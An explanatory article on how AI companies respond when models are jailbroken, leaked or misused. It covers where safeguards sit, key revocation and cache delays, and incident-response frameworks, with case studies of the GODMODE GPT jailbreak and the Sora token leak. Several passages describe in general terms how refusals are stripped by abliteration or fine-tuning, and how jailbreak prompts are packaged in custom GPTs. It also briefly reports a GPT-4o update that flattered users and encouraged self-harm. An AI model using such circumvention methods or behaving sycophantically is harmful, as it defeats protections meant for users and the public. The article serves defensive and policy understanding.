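# How AI companies withdraw leaked, jailbroken or misused models

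## What a company can and cannot switch off

AI companies sometimes lose control over who uses their models, or for what. A customer's access key ends up on a public website, or somebody publishes a trick that gets a chatbot to answer questions it should refuse. Occasionally, a copy of the model itself turns up on a file-sharing network. Companies respond by cancelling keys, closing accounts, tightening filters, taking products offline and sending legal letters. Whether a company could quickly recall a powerful model that got out without its safety restrictions, as many people assume, depends mostly on who holds the file containing the model.

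The file contains the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model writes useful text. A language model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for practical purposes, a very long list of these numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion of them, as its name indicates. Anyone who has the weights and strong enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or a connection to its servers.

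OpenAI put those weights online for anyone to download, which makes gpt-oss-120b an open-weight model. Most of the strongest models are hosted models, whose weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users reach them over the internet, for example through a chat website. Other software uses an API (application programming interface), sending the user's text to the server with an API key, a secret string that identifies and authorises the account behind the request. The server checks the key, adds any standing instructions (the system prompt), runs the model and returns only the answer.

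*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025, one hosted and one downloadable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because users had their own copies. They were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

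### Where the safeguards sit

The term "safeguards" loosely covers everything that limits harmful use. In September 2026, OpenAI described its own as layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection and disruption of abuse after the fact. Most of these layers are separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and the result is stored in the numbers in the model's file. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards without changing those numbers. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single narrow task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a family of models in July 2026, reports adaptive, many-turn jailbreak attempts against the models without the full set of production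 safeguards. The scores therefore measure little besides the trained refusals.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests or answers, and block those they judge harmful. Some of the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor the model as it writes and can stop an answer partway through. Other automated systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers, and work on frontier AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5 explains that when a classifier is triggered in the app, an older model takes over the request and the app notifies the user. Software using the API gets a refusal by default, along with a category for the reason.

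System prompts can be safeguards too. Anthropic found in tests that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that parts of child safety needed work. The company largely dealt with this by rewriting its website's system prompt, and left changes to the training for later releases. This is an easy and sensible fix for a hosted product, but it would have no effect when someone runs the weights without that prompt.

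The remaining safeguards are identity checks, monitoring and bans, which apply to the account. Account-level safeguards can also affect how the model responds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company trained the model so that it can refuse more broadly when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. A copied model file would keep this trained ability but would lack the flag, which comes from OpenAI's own records.

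The only safeguard in a copy of the weights is the refusal training, and that can be removed. Casper and colleagues call outside filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model, and say that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Abliteration, which edits the weights directly, can also stop a model from refusing.

### Why companies keep unrestricted versions

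An unrestricted model answers requests that the standard version refuses. Companies make such models deliberately, first of all to find out what a model can do. If a model refuses a test question about pathogens, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have answered. Anthropic therefore tests versions without safeguards or harmlessness training, which it calls "helpful-only" snapshots. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

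*Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes one such experiment. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no trial of this kind for the six other companies it covered. This method of measuring danger is hard to improve on, but it requires giving contractors access to the model without its safeguards.

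Security work supplies a more commercial reason. A defender who wants to know whether a published flaw affects her own network has to make roughly the same request as an attacker. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how the model at each level handles the same task. The default GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate an attack on a known flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, broke into a test system. OpenAI asks for stronger verification and closer control of the account in exchange for this access. By August 2026 the model had a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across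 the leading models.

How these versions differ from the standard models matters if weights are stolen. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive, so its permissiveness is in the weights. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as the public model, Fable 5, but runs with some safeguards lifted through a server setting. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

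A company can also turn off its safeguards by mistake. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with models and rate them, between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of contractors at about 50,000 and reports that outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. The setting responsible, meant only for internal use, turned off logging as well as blocking. Anthropic later used another model to review the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the lapse raises doubts about how well a company knows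 where its unfiltered models are running.

Most people with legitimate access to such versions have a login or a key rather than the weights. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after incidents in which Claude models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems during tests. It asks outside evaluators to block all connections from their test environments except to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside those environments.

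### Four events that people call a leak

The word "leak" gets attached to at least four different events, and the company is in a different position after each.

Someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, may wrap it in a custom chatbot or a website and advertise the result as an uncensored version. Every question still goes to the company's servers, where the same model answers it, so the company can close the account, remove the chatbot or block the prompt for all users. It cannot recall the prompt itself, which others may already have saved, so it has to make the prompt stop working. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, adds a countermeasure and tests again. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6.

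A credential can be stolen or shared without any safeguard failing, as when a programmer leaves an API key in public code or an employee gives a login to a friend. Whoever has the credential gets the same access as its owner, which may be to the ordinary filtered model or to something much less filtered. The company still controls the weights and the filters, and it can revoke the credential, after which the server refuses further requests made with it. The misuse is hard to notice because the traffic arrives under a genuine customer's name.

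Some hosted models are restricted to approved users. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. An outsider might gain access to a model like that, or an approved user might use it for an unapproved purpose. The outsider might use a stolen key, so one incident can involve both key theft and unauthorised use of a restricted model. The stakes can be higher than in an ordinary key theft, because the filters that would normally stop the thief may be off by design. The company can end the access because the weights remain on its servers. But it may not know at first which of its partners' requests are illegitimate, and shutting everyone out also stops the defensive work.

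*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to emergency responses for AI companies, recommends keeping a list of approved users so that a company can cut off everyone else and leave vetted customers connected. In one of the guide's hypothetical scenarios, the company considers this but removes all access instead, because attackers with a capable enough model of their own could break into the vetted accounts.

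When somebody copies the weights outside the company, the new holder can run the model without an access key or the company's filters, and the company has no log of what they do. The company can send a takedown notice, which is a legal demand, usually on copyright grounds, that a website remove the file. It can also sue, and it can stop its own distribution of the model. Casper and colleagues grant that withdrawing a service can make a model much less accessible, but they say no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. O'Brien and colleagues leave models with public weights out of their guide because, they say, the restrictions it discusses are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

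Companies therefore have to focus on preventing theft. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, the saved copies of its weights. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Neither company considers the problem solved. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state attacker "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were making this a priority.

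### What "pulled" and "quickly" can mean

The claim that a leaked unrestricted model would be pulled quickly is vague, mostly because headlines tend to use "pulled" for nearly every way a company can restrict a model. O'Brien and colleagues sort these options into limits on particular users, how often they can use the model, its features and its permitted purposes, with shutdown as the most extreme option.

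The weakest form of withdrawal is cutting off one user, which companies do all the time. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A company can also remove one product, such as a custom chatbot, while the underlying model stays available to everyone else. People who read a news story about either action may wrongly think that a model has been withdrawn.

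Companies sometimes take a model offline for everyone. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it wrote toxic things, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases but warn against relying on them, because neither model had been available long enough for other businesses to build on it. A company may hesitate much longer if hospitals or banks would lose a service they depend on. The decision can also start outside the company. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that the suspension of both models on 12 June 2026 followed a US government directive.

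In the strongest sense, switching off a model means leaving no copy of it. A company can do this if the model has never left its servers, by deleting the weights or destroying the hardware that stores them. Once other people have the weights, the company can delete only its own copies, and the others will run as before.

The exposure window runs from the first unauthorised use of a model until access ends. Companies prefer to count from when they discovered the use, which can be much later. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, The Next Web reported, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

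## How access is withdrawn, step by step

Closing the access route is often the fast part, and took Anthropic 90 minutes in the contractors' case. It is one step in a sequence that starts with an alert and continues through triage (working out whether the alert is real and how serious it is), containment, investigation, repair and notification until service is restored. O'Brien and colleagues adapted their version of this sequence from a computer-security guide by NIST, the US standards agency. Companies follow the order loosely in practice, and one that is sure an account is malicious may well ban it first and work out what happened afterwards.

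### Who notices and who decides

Most large providers use software to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Careful checks are too slow and expensive to run on everything while the user waits, so in October 2024 Anthropic planned to have a small model scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

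Companies also depend on reports from customers who see requests they never made, researchers who find jailbreaks, and outside services that scan public code for exposed keys. These reports are of little use if they go unread for days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a team to monitor the company's main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Some alerts are wrong, and others come from security tests that the company approved. If the threshold for an alert is too low, analysts get so many that they stop treating them as emergencies. Anthropic has drafted a scale for sorting jailbreaks by severity. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour. They can find a violation, pass the case on for a deeper investigation or dismiss it. Once they decide that a user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI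 aims to revoke access immediately, but it gives no figure for how long a flagged conversation waits for a reviewer.

Software makes some of the smaller decisions automatically. OpenAI described its practice in 2024 in a transparency report required by the EU's Digital Services Act. One automated system counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse, although human reviewers typically identified the violations. Another could remove custom versions of ChatGPT built by users, called GPTs, from OpenAI's store.

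O'Brien and colleagues think automatic action makes sense where a person would be too slow. If a model starts writing out the design of a pathogen, a filter has to stop the text before the user receives it. They still want people to be able to step in, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

Restricting a whole model affects far more customers, so more senior staff tend to make the decision. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an analyst alert the head of the security team, who can take the matter to the chief information security officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, leaves the final decision on deployment plans to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They base it on a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This process suits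 planned releases but not emergencies, because the risk reports appear only every three to six months.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive and the security chief are asleep. The head of the security team shuts it down without waiting for permission, because the company's response plan allows it. They compare this shared authority to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. The drawback is that more people can stop the service by mistake.

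It is hard to tell from outside how many companies have emergency response plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) prints survey answers on emergency response from two companies. OpenAI said it had formal plans, response leads, staff on call and the ability to roll back a model worldwide. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could return to an earlier version globally within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill. Both companies' answers were self-reported, though OpenAI had publicly used its rollback on GPT-4o.

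### What a company can restrict

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what to do when a model proves dangerous after release, and set out a framework for responding. Their list of measures draws heavily on a paper from the same year by Shevlane and colleagues, and they expected some staff at AI companies to know the measures already. The list has five categories.

| What the company restricts | Options on the list |
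|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or keep a list of approved users and cut off everyone else |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications |
| Capabilities and features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can consider at once, reset long conversations, stop customers from training the model further, limit how independently it acts |
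| Use cases | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower model, cut off tools such as web browsing |
| The whole model (shutdown) | Withdraw it from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

The list is mainly meant to give companies options short of a shutdown, which they may delay for fear of losing customers to a competitor.

Which restriction helps depends on how the model causes harm. A cap on requests helps against someone mass-producing misinformation, because the harm grows with volume. It does little against a user who needs only one good answer about a dangerous pathogen, so a filter makes more sense in that case. Use-case rules are harder to enforce, because the company has to know who its customers are and what they are doing with the model.

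Companies can also combine measures. In another hypothetical case from the paper, a company cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except vetted customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the attackers before lifting the limit.

By the companies' own accounts, much of the list is now ordinary practice. OpenAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they could quickly restrict particular functions, such as tool use or web browsing. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, also describes measures against single items, such as blocking a shared conversation or hiding a GPT. Approved-user lists have become a normal way to release the most capable cybersecurity models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues mostly had emergency use in mind.

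### What changes on the server

The server for a hosted model usually checks each request before running the model. It looks up the API key to find the account and organisation it belongs to, then confirms that both are in good standing, may use the requested model, and have not exceeded their limit. If any check fails, the server returns an error without running the model. The company therefore only has to change a database record to withdraw access, and does not need to alter the model's weights.

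Who loses access depends on which record the company disables. Disabling a key blocks both the customer and anyone who stole it, but the customer's other keys still work. Suspending the organisation blocks all of its keys. A banned person can try to open a new account, so OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. If the company disables the model's name, requests for that model fail for everyone.

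Customers can disable their own keys, which is often the quickest remedy for a stolen one. Anthropic's help page *What should I do if I suspect my API key has been…* tells them to revoke the key immediately and create another. Some systems also let customers disable a key reversibly. Anthropic's *Update API Key* lets an administrator mark a key active, inactive or archived. An inactive key can be reactivated, but archiving is permanent, according to Docs.rs' *claude-api 0.5.2*, the documentation for an independent code library.

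Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar choice on Bedrock, its service for using various companies' models. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains how to deactivate, reset or delete a long-term key. Deactivation makes it easier to act on a suspicion, because the customer can switch the key back on if the traffic turns out to be legitimate.

Instead of refusing requests, the provider can keep the customer's service working by pointing the model name in the customer's software to an older version. It can also reroute single requests, as Anthropic does when it sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. Rerouting is much less disruptive than an outage, but it helps only if the older model lacks the problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it cannot tell whether they have the same problem.

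These changes don't take effect everywhere at once. A large service runs on many servers around the world, and looking up every key in one central database would slow them down. Each server may instead keep a temporary local copy of recent results, called a cache, and a deleted key keeps working on any server whose cache is out of date. Unkey, which sells key-management software, tells customers to allow up to 60 seconds for a deletion to spread worldwide.

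Google's delay was much longer. Aikido Security found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes, and that the customer's control panel didn't show this. If the project used Google's Gemini models, someone with the deleted key could still download uploaded files and stored conversations. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* describes the test, in which researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until valid responses had stopped for several minutes. The median delay was about 16 minutes over ten trials in two days.

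Ten trials are too few to establish the typical delay precisely, but they show that a key could still be accepted after it was deleted. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it in May 2026 as a bug of the highest priority. A long delay was evidently not technically necessary, even at Google. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google's service-account keys, which programs use to identify themselves, stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key in about a minute.

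Logins can cause a similar delay. After a user signs in to a website, the browser typically holds a session token, a temporary pass that saves the user from entering a password again. If the servers accept the token without checking the account again, a banned user can keep using the service until the token expires. The company has to cancel open sessions as well as the account, and stop any long tasks the user has left running.

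Some people use a model through another company's app or cloud platform, so the model's developer cannot always cut them off directly. A business that builds an app on someone else's model may send all its users' requests through one key, which makes them look like a single customer. The developer can then ask the business to find the user responsible, which takes time, or cut off everyone who uses the app. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their own platforms, with their own accounts and keys. A change on Anthropic's platform does not automatically reach them, whether it removes access or restores it. Anthropic scheduled Fable 5's return to its own products for 1 July 2026, but promised to restore it on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", without giving a date.

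### How long the exposure lasts

The exposure window is the sum of three delays:

Exposure window = detection delay + decision delay + time for the change to take effect

An invented example shows how much each part matters. Suppose a thief uses a stolen key that allows 1,000 requests a minute. The company notices after ten minutes, takes four minutes to decide, and the change takes one more to reach all its servers. The window is 15 minutes, so the thief gets at most 15,000 answers. If the company notices only after two weeks, the window is about 20,160 minutes, and the thief can get up to about 20 million answers.

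If the change takes 23 minutes to spread, as in the slowest of the Google trials, the window in the fast case grows from 15 minutes to 37, and the maximum more than doubles to 37,000. In the two-week case, the extra 22 minutes add about 0.1 percent. Quick revocation therefore makes a large difference only when the company also notices misuse quickly.

A rate limit helps when detection is slow because it works before anyone has noticed a problem. At ten requests a minute, the same stolen key would yield about 200,000 answers in two weeks instead of 20 million. But the thief might need only one of them, so the number of answers is a poor measure of the harm.

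### Investigation and repair

After closing the access route, the company has to find out how the intruder got in, what they did and whether they have another way back. O'Brien and colleagues mention that analysts may investigate first, leaving an attacker connected for a while to learn who they are and what they want. This can be reasonable when the intruder is only looking around, but it is much harder to defend if the model is answering questions about weapons in the meantime.

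The fix depends on the cause. If a thief stole a key, the customer needs a new key and a safer place to keep it. After a jailbreak, the company could retrain the model to refuse, but retraining a small classifier that screens traffic is usually cheaper and faster.

To retrain a classifier, engineers collect examples of the successful jailbreak and generate many variations on them. They add harmless requests so that the classifier does not learn to block anything that looks similar. After training, they test the new version on attacks it has not seen and on ordinary traffic, then deploy it. Anthropic's October 2024 plan followed this general pattern. If no patch was ready, the company would, as a stopgap, adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules and send unclear cases to human reviewers.

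In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well such retraining works when the defender has seen very few attacks. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. They measured how well a filter could recover after being beaten, rather than trying to build one that nobody could beat.

Their benchmark used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that checked incoming prompts. The defender saw only a few successful examples of each strategy, in some tests just one. Another model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and the researchers tried five ways of using them. Retraining the filter on the variations together with harmless prompts worked best. After a single example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average,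 and that of modified versions the filter had not seen by 93.6%. Blocking suspicious patterns of text also worked well against unmodified attacks, but lost much more of its effect against modified ones.

When the researchers retrained the filter without the variations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when they used all 1,000. The retrained filter also refused few additional harmless prompts, but it might refuse more in real use, since the researchers took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection of conversations.

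"Rapid" in the paper's title refers to needing few examples. Peng and colleagues did not time a company's response, and they assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer had gone out. They also accept that the approach may be inadequate where a single answer can do substantial harm. The exposure window includes at least one successful jailbreak, because the company needs an example to learn from. The method suits misuse that takes many attempts or a long series of conversations, because the company may be able to repair the filter before much harm is done.

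Later work has tried to make the updating continuous, but a filter that keeps learning new attacks may forget old ones. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the filter learns from prompts that look unlike its training data. After the last update, its median score on familiar prompts was 85%, better than the alternatives tested. The score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The filter needed more updating to handle attacks disguised by an encoding or a less common language.

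*DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against an automated adversary that keeps developing new jailbreaks, instead of waiting for real attacks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a filter that blocked every message would score 100%.

The best evidence on timing comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, updates a filter in commercial use. Updating the filter by hand took 40 to 90 hours for each new threat, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort. It generates around 4,000 training examples in each round and concentrates on the kinds of mistake the current filter makes. In two months, it handled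 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

These are the company's own figures for a small filter with 1.7 billion parameters. Each round begins only after staff have confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples, far more than the single example in the 2024 benchmark. The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time needed to notice the threat and gather those examples. Still, a repair within a day of confirmation is an improvement on the manual process, and it is probably a fairer guide than the benchmark to what "rapid" means in practice.

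Some repairs take much longer. Anthropic spent several weeks revising Fable 5's biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. The work wasn't urgent because its purpose was to let more legitimate research through. A rushed fix can flag more legitimate work instead. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests than the version it replaced.

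### Notices, appeals and restored service

O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling customers about a withdrawal in order of how much they stand to lose. Businesses whose failure could endanger people should hear first and have an agreed substitute, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough.

Companies report some cases to the authorities. OpenAI contacts the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to other people, and Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. The law also sets deadlines for reporting some incidents.

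A company needs contracts that allow it to act at short notice. OpenAI makes continued access conditional on its terms of use and usage policies. When a user breaks these rules, OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, the user's record and any legal requirements, and can then limit or end access. It says it "may" notify the user and give reasons, so it is free to act without warning. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a gentler procedure for GPTs. OpenAI can stop a GPT from being distributed without closing its builder's account, and the builder can remove the offending material or appeal from within the product.

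Users can appeal other decisions by email or through customer support. OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that a person reviewed appeals against closed accounts. The appeal starts after access has ended, so a business that OpenAI bans by mistake goes without the service until someone reviews its case.

Providers often promise large customers, by contract, a minimum amount of time online or a maximum time to fix a fault. These promises can lead a provider to bring back a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise companies to write emergency exceptions into these contracts and settle in advance what refunds they would owe.

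A customer whose key was stolen can regain access within minutes with a new one. For restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues recommend an "extremely high bar": extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and a formal authorisation process. If the company cannot find a reliable fix, they say, it should consider retiring the model permanently.

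## Two releases shut down within hours: GODMODE GPT and the Sora leak, 2024

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2024 resemble the quick withdrawal that people expect when a model is leaked or unrestricted. In May, a well-known jailbreaker published a version of ChatGPT that answered forbidden requests. In November, a group of artists opened an unreleased video model to the public. Each lasted a few hours. Nobody outside OpenAI obtained the weights of either model, although headlines described a jailbroken GPT-4o and a leaked Sora.

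### GODMODE GPT, May 2024

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. A paying ChatGPT user could write standing instructions, add reference files or connections to outside services, and share the result as a chatbot with its own name. In *Exploring GPTs*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that they first struck him as "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning the standard model with ready-made prompts, though he later warmed to them. Building a GPT does not change the model's weights. When someone opens a custom GPT, OpenAI's server adds the builder's instructions to the conversation and the ordinary model answers.

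A builder can therefore put a jailbreak in the instructions, and users can use it without knowing the prompt. An anonymous user called Pliny the Prompter did this with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Pliny claims to be a white hat hacker, someone who breaks into systems to expose their flaws. On 29 May 2024, he announced "GODMODE GPT" on X and said it had a built-in jailbreak prompt. He had made it with OpenAI's own editor, and it ran on the ChatGPT website. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), it gave instructions for making illegal drugs and napalm.

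Journalists at the news site Futurism tried the GPT and got help with hot-wiring a car. According to the technology site BGR, OpenAI told them that it knew about the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". By then the post had also spread on X, so either the posts or the journalists could have alerted the company. The GPT disappeared a few hours after Pliny announced it. Neither outlet gave exact times, so "a few hours" is the best available estimate of how long the GPT was online.

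OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a prompt that got past its safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. OpenAI eventually blocked that prompt, but sixteen days after the launch Pliny still had a jailbreak that worked well enough to release to the public as GODMODE GPT.

Deleting GODMODE GPT removed the chatbot and its instructions from the website but did not change GPT-4o. The same jailbreak could still work in an ordinary chat or another GPT until OpenAI blocked the prompt itself. BGR's writer was certain that OpenAI had also acted against copies, but in its statement the company confirmed only that it had acted against this GPT.

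OpenAI later banned Pliny's account and then reinstated it. A ban goes further than deleting a GPT because the person can't build another from the same account.

### The Sora leak, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, which generates video from a written description, in February 2024. By November it had still not released the model, but hundreds of artists had early access as testers. On Tuesday 26 November, some of them published a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora to generate videos of up to ten seconds. The group called itself "Sora PR Puppets" and at first did not name its members.

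The Hugging Face page was only a form connected to OpenAI's servers, which generated every video. It was easy to assume that Sora itself had been posted there, because developers use Hugging Face to publish downloadable models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked* explained that the group had used its own authentication tokens, secret strings that work much like API keys. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the developer Tibor Blaho examined the code and found that it sent requests to OpenAI's Sora API with fixed login data. Most of the clips that people shared carried OpenAI's watermark.

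According to Videomaker's *OpenAI Sora video generator leaked by unhappy testers*, an account on X posted the link with the news that Sora had leaked. People seem to have understood that access might not last. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quoted one user who wrote, "It can be shut down anytime, try it now!" The queue soon grew long.

The page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. Eastern time. The artists said that OpenAI had shut down early access after three hours, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI Sora leaked in protest of art washing* also said the page was up for around three hours. If so, the page went up at about 9 a.m. or a little earlier.

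Reporters weren't sure at first whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had cut the connection. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". The pause affected everyone in the early-access programme, including artists who had no part in the protest. OpenAI could presumably have revoked only the tokens the page was using, but other members of the group might have supplied new ones. OpenAI also had little to lose from a wider shutdown, since the testers were using an unfinished product for free.

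The artists were protesting about how OpenAI ran the programme. In an open letter on the page, they complained that hundreds of artists were testing the model and reporting bugs without pay for a company worth $150 billion. The main reward was a chance to have a Sora-made film screened, and OpenAI would choose only a few. Testers also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video widely. The artists concluded that OpenAI wanted them for publicity more than for criticism, and called this "art washing". They said they did not object to AI as a tool for art. More than 600 artists had signed the letter by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024).

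OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback or even use Sora. It said the artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first, and promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events. It asked testers only to use the tool "responsibly" and not to share confidential details. TechCrunch noted that the company didn't clarify what responsible use meant or which details were confidential.

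The letter also recommended several open-source video models, including CogVideoX and Mochi 1. If the artists had put up a page that ran one of these models on their own computers, OpenAI could not have switched it off.

### Why OpenAI could stop both so easily

OpenAI detected both releases almost immediately. Pliny and the artists wanted an audience, so he announced his GPT on X and they attached an open letter to their Sora release. OpenAI didn't have to search millions of ordinary requests for suspicious traffic, because the public links led directly to what it had to disable. BGR concluded that anyone who wants a jailbroken GPT to last should avoid sharing it publicly.

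The decision was also easy, because few if any businesses can have depended on a GPT that was hours old or on a research preview. Both models ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could shut off access without anyone's cooperation.

OpenAI's remedy was more complete for Sora than for GODMODE GPT. The Sora leak depended on the tokens, so cutting off access ended it. The public was left with some short videos and a few details from the page's code, such as the existence of a faster "turbo" version. Removing GODMODE GPT stopped only one use of a flaw that OpenAI still had to fix. But that removal affected only GODMODE's users, while the Sora shutdown interrupted every tester's work.

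These cases therefore support the belief that companies withdraw models quickly, but only for hosted models whose misuse is public. Rule-breaking GPTs that nobody advertises to the press would be a better test of that belief.

### How well OpenAI polices the GPT store

"Girlfriend" chatbots appeared in OpenAI's store for user-made GPTs within two days of its opening, although OpenAI prohibits GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. TechCrunch also found GPTs that claimed to jailbreak ChatGPT, according to *A report exposes policy violations in OpenAI's GPT Store*. Others had already tried Pliny's idea, with less publicity.

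The most systematic evidence comes from *Towards Safer Chatbots* by Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), whose results reached newspapers in June 2026. They tested 782 custom GPTs and found that 58.7% broke OpenAI's usage policies at least once. This figure is not an estimate for the whole store, because they searched for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" to find GPTs that might break the rules on romance, privacy and academic dishonesty.

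For each GPT, the researchers used a language model to write five blunt requests, based on the GPT's title and description, that it could not fulfill without breaking the relevant rule. They submitted these automatically through the ChatGPT website and used GPT-4o to judge the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's policy that they had written. A GPT failed if even one of its five answers broke that policy. GPT-4o's judgments matched a human reviewer's on 39 of 40 exchanges, though this is a small sample. The researchers had also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but dropped them from the main study because human reviewers could hardly agree on which answers broke the rules.

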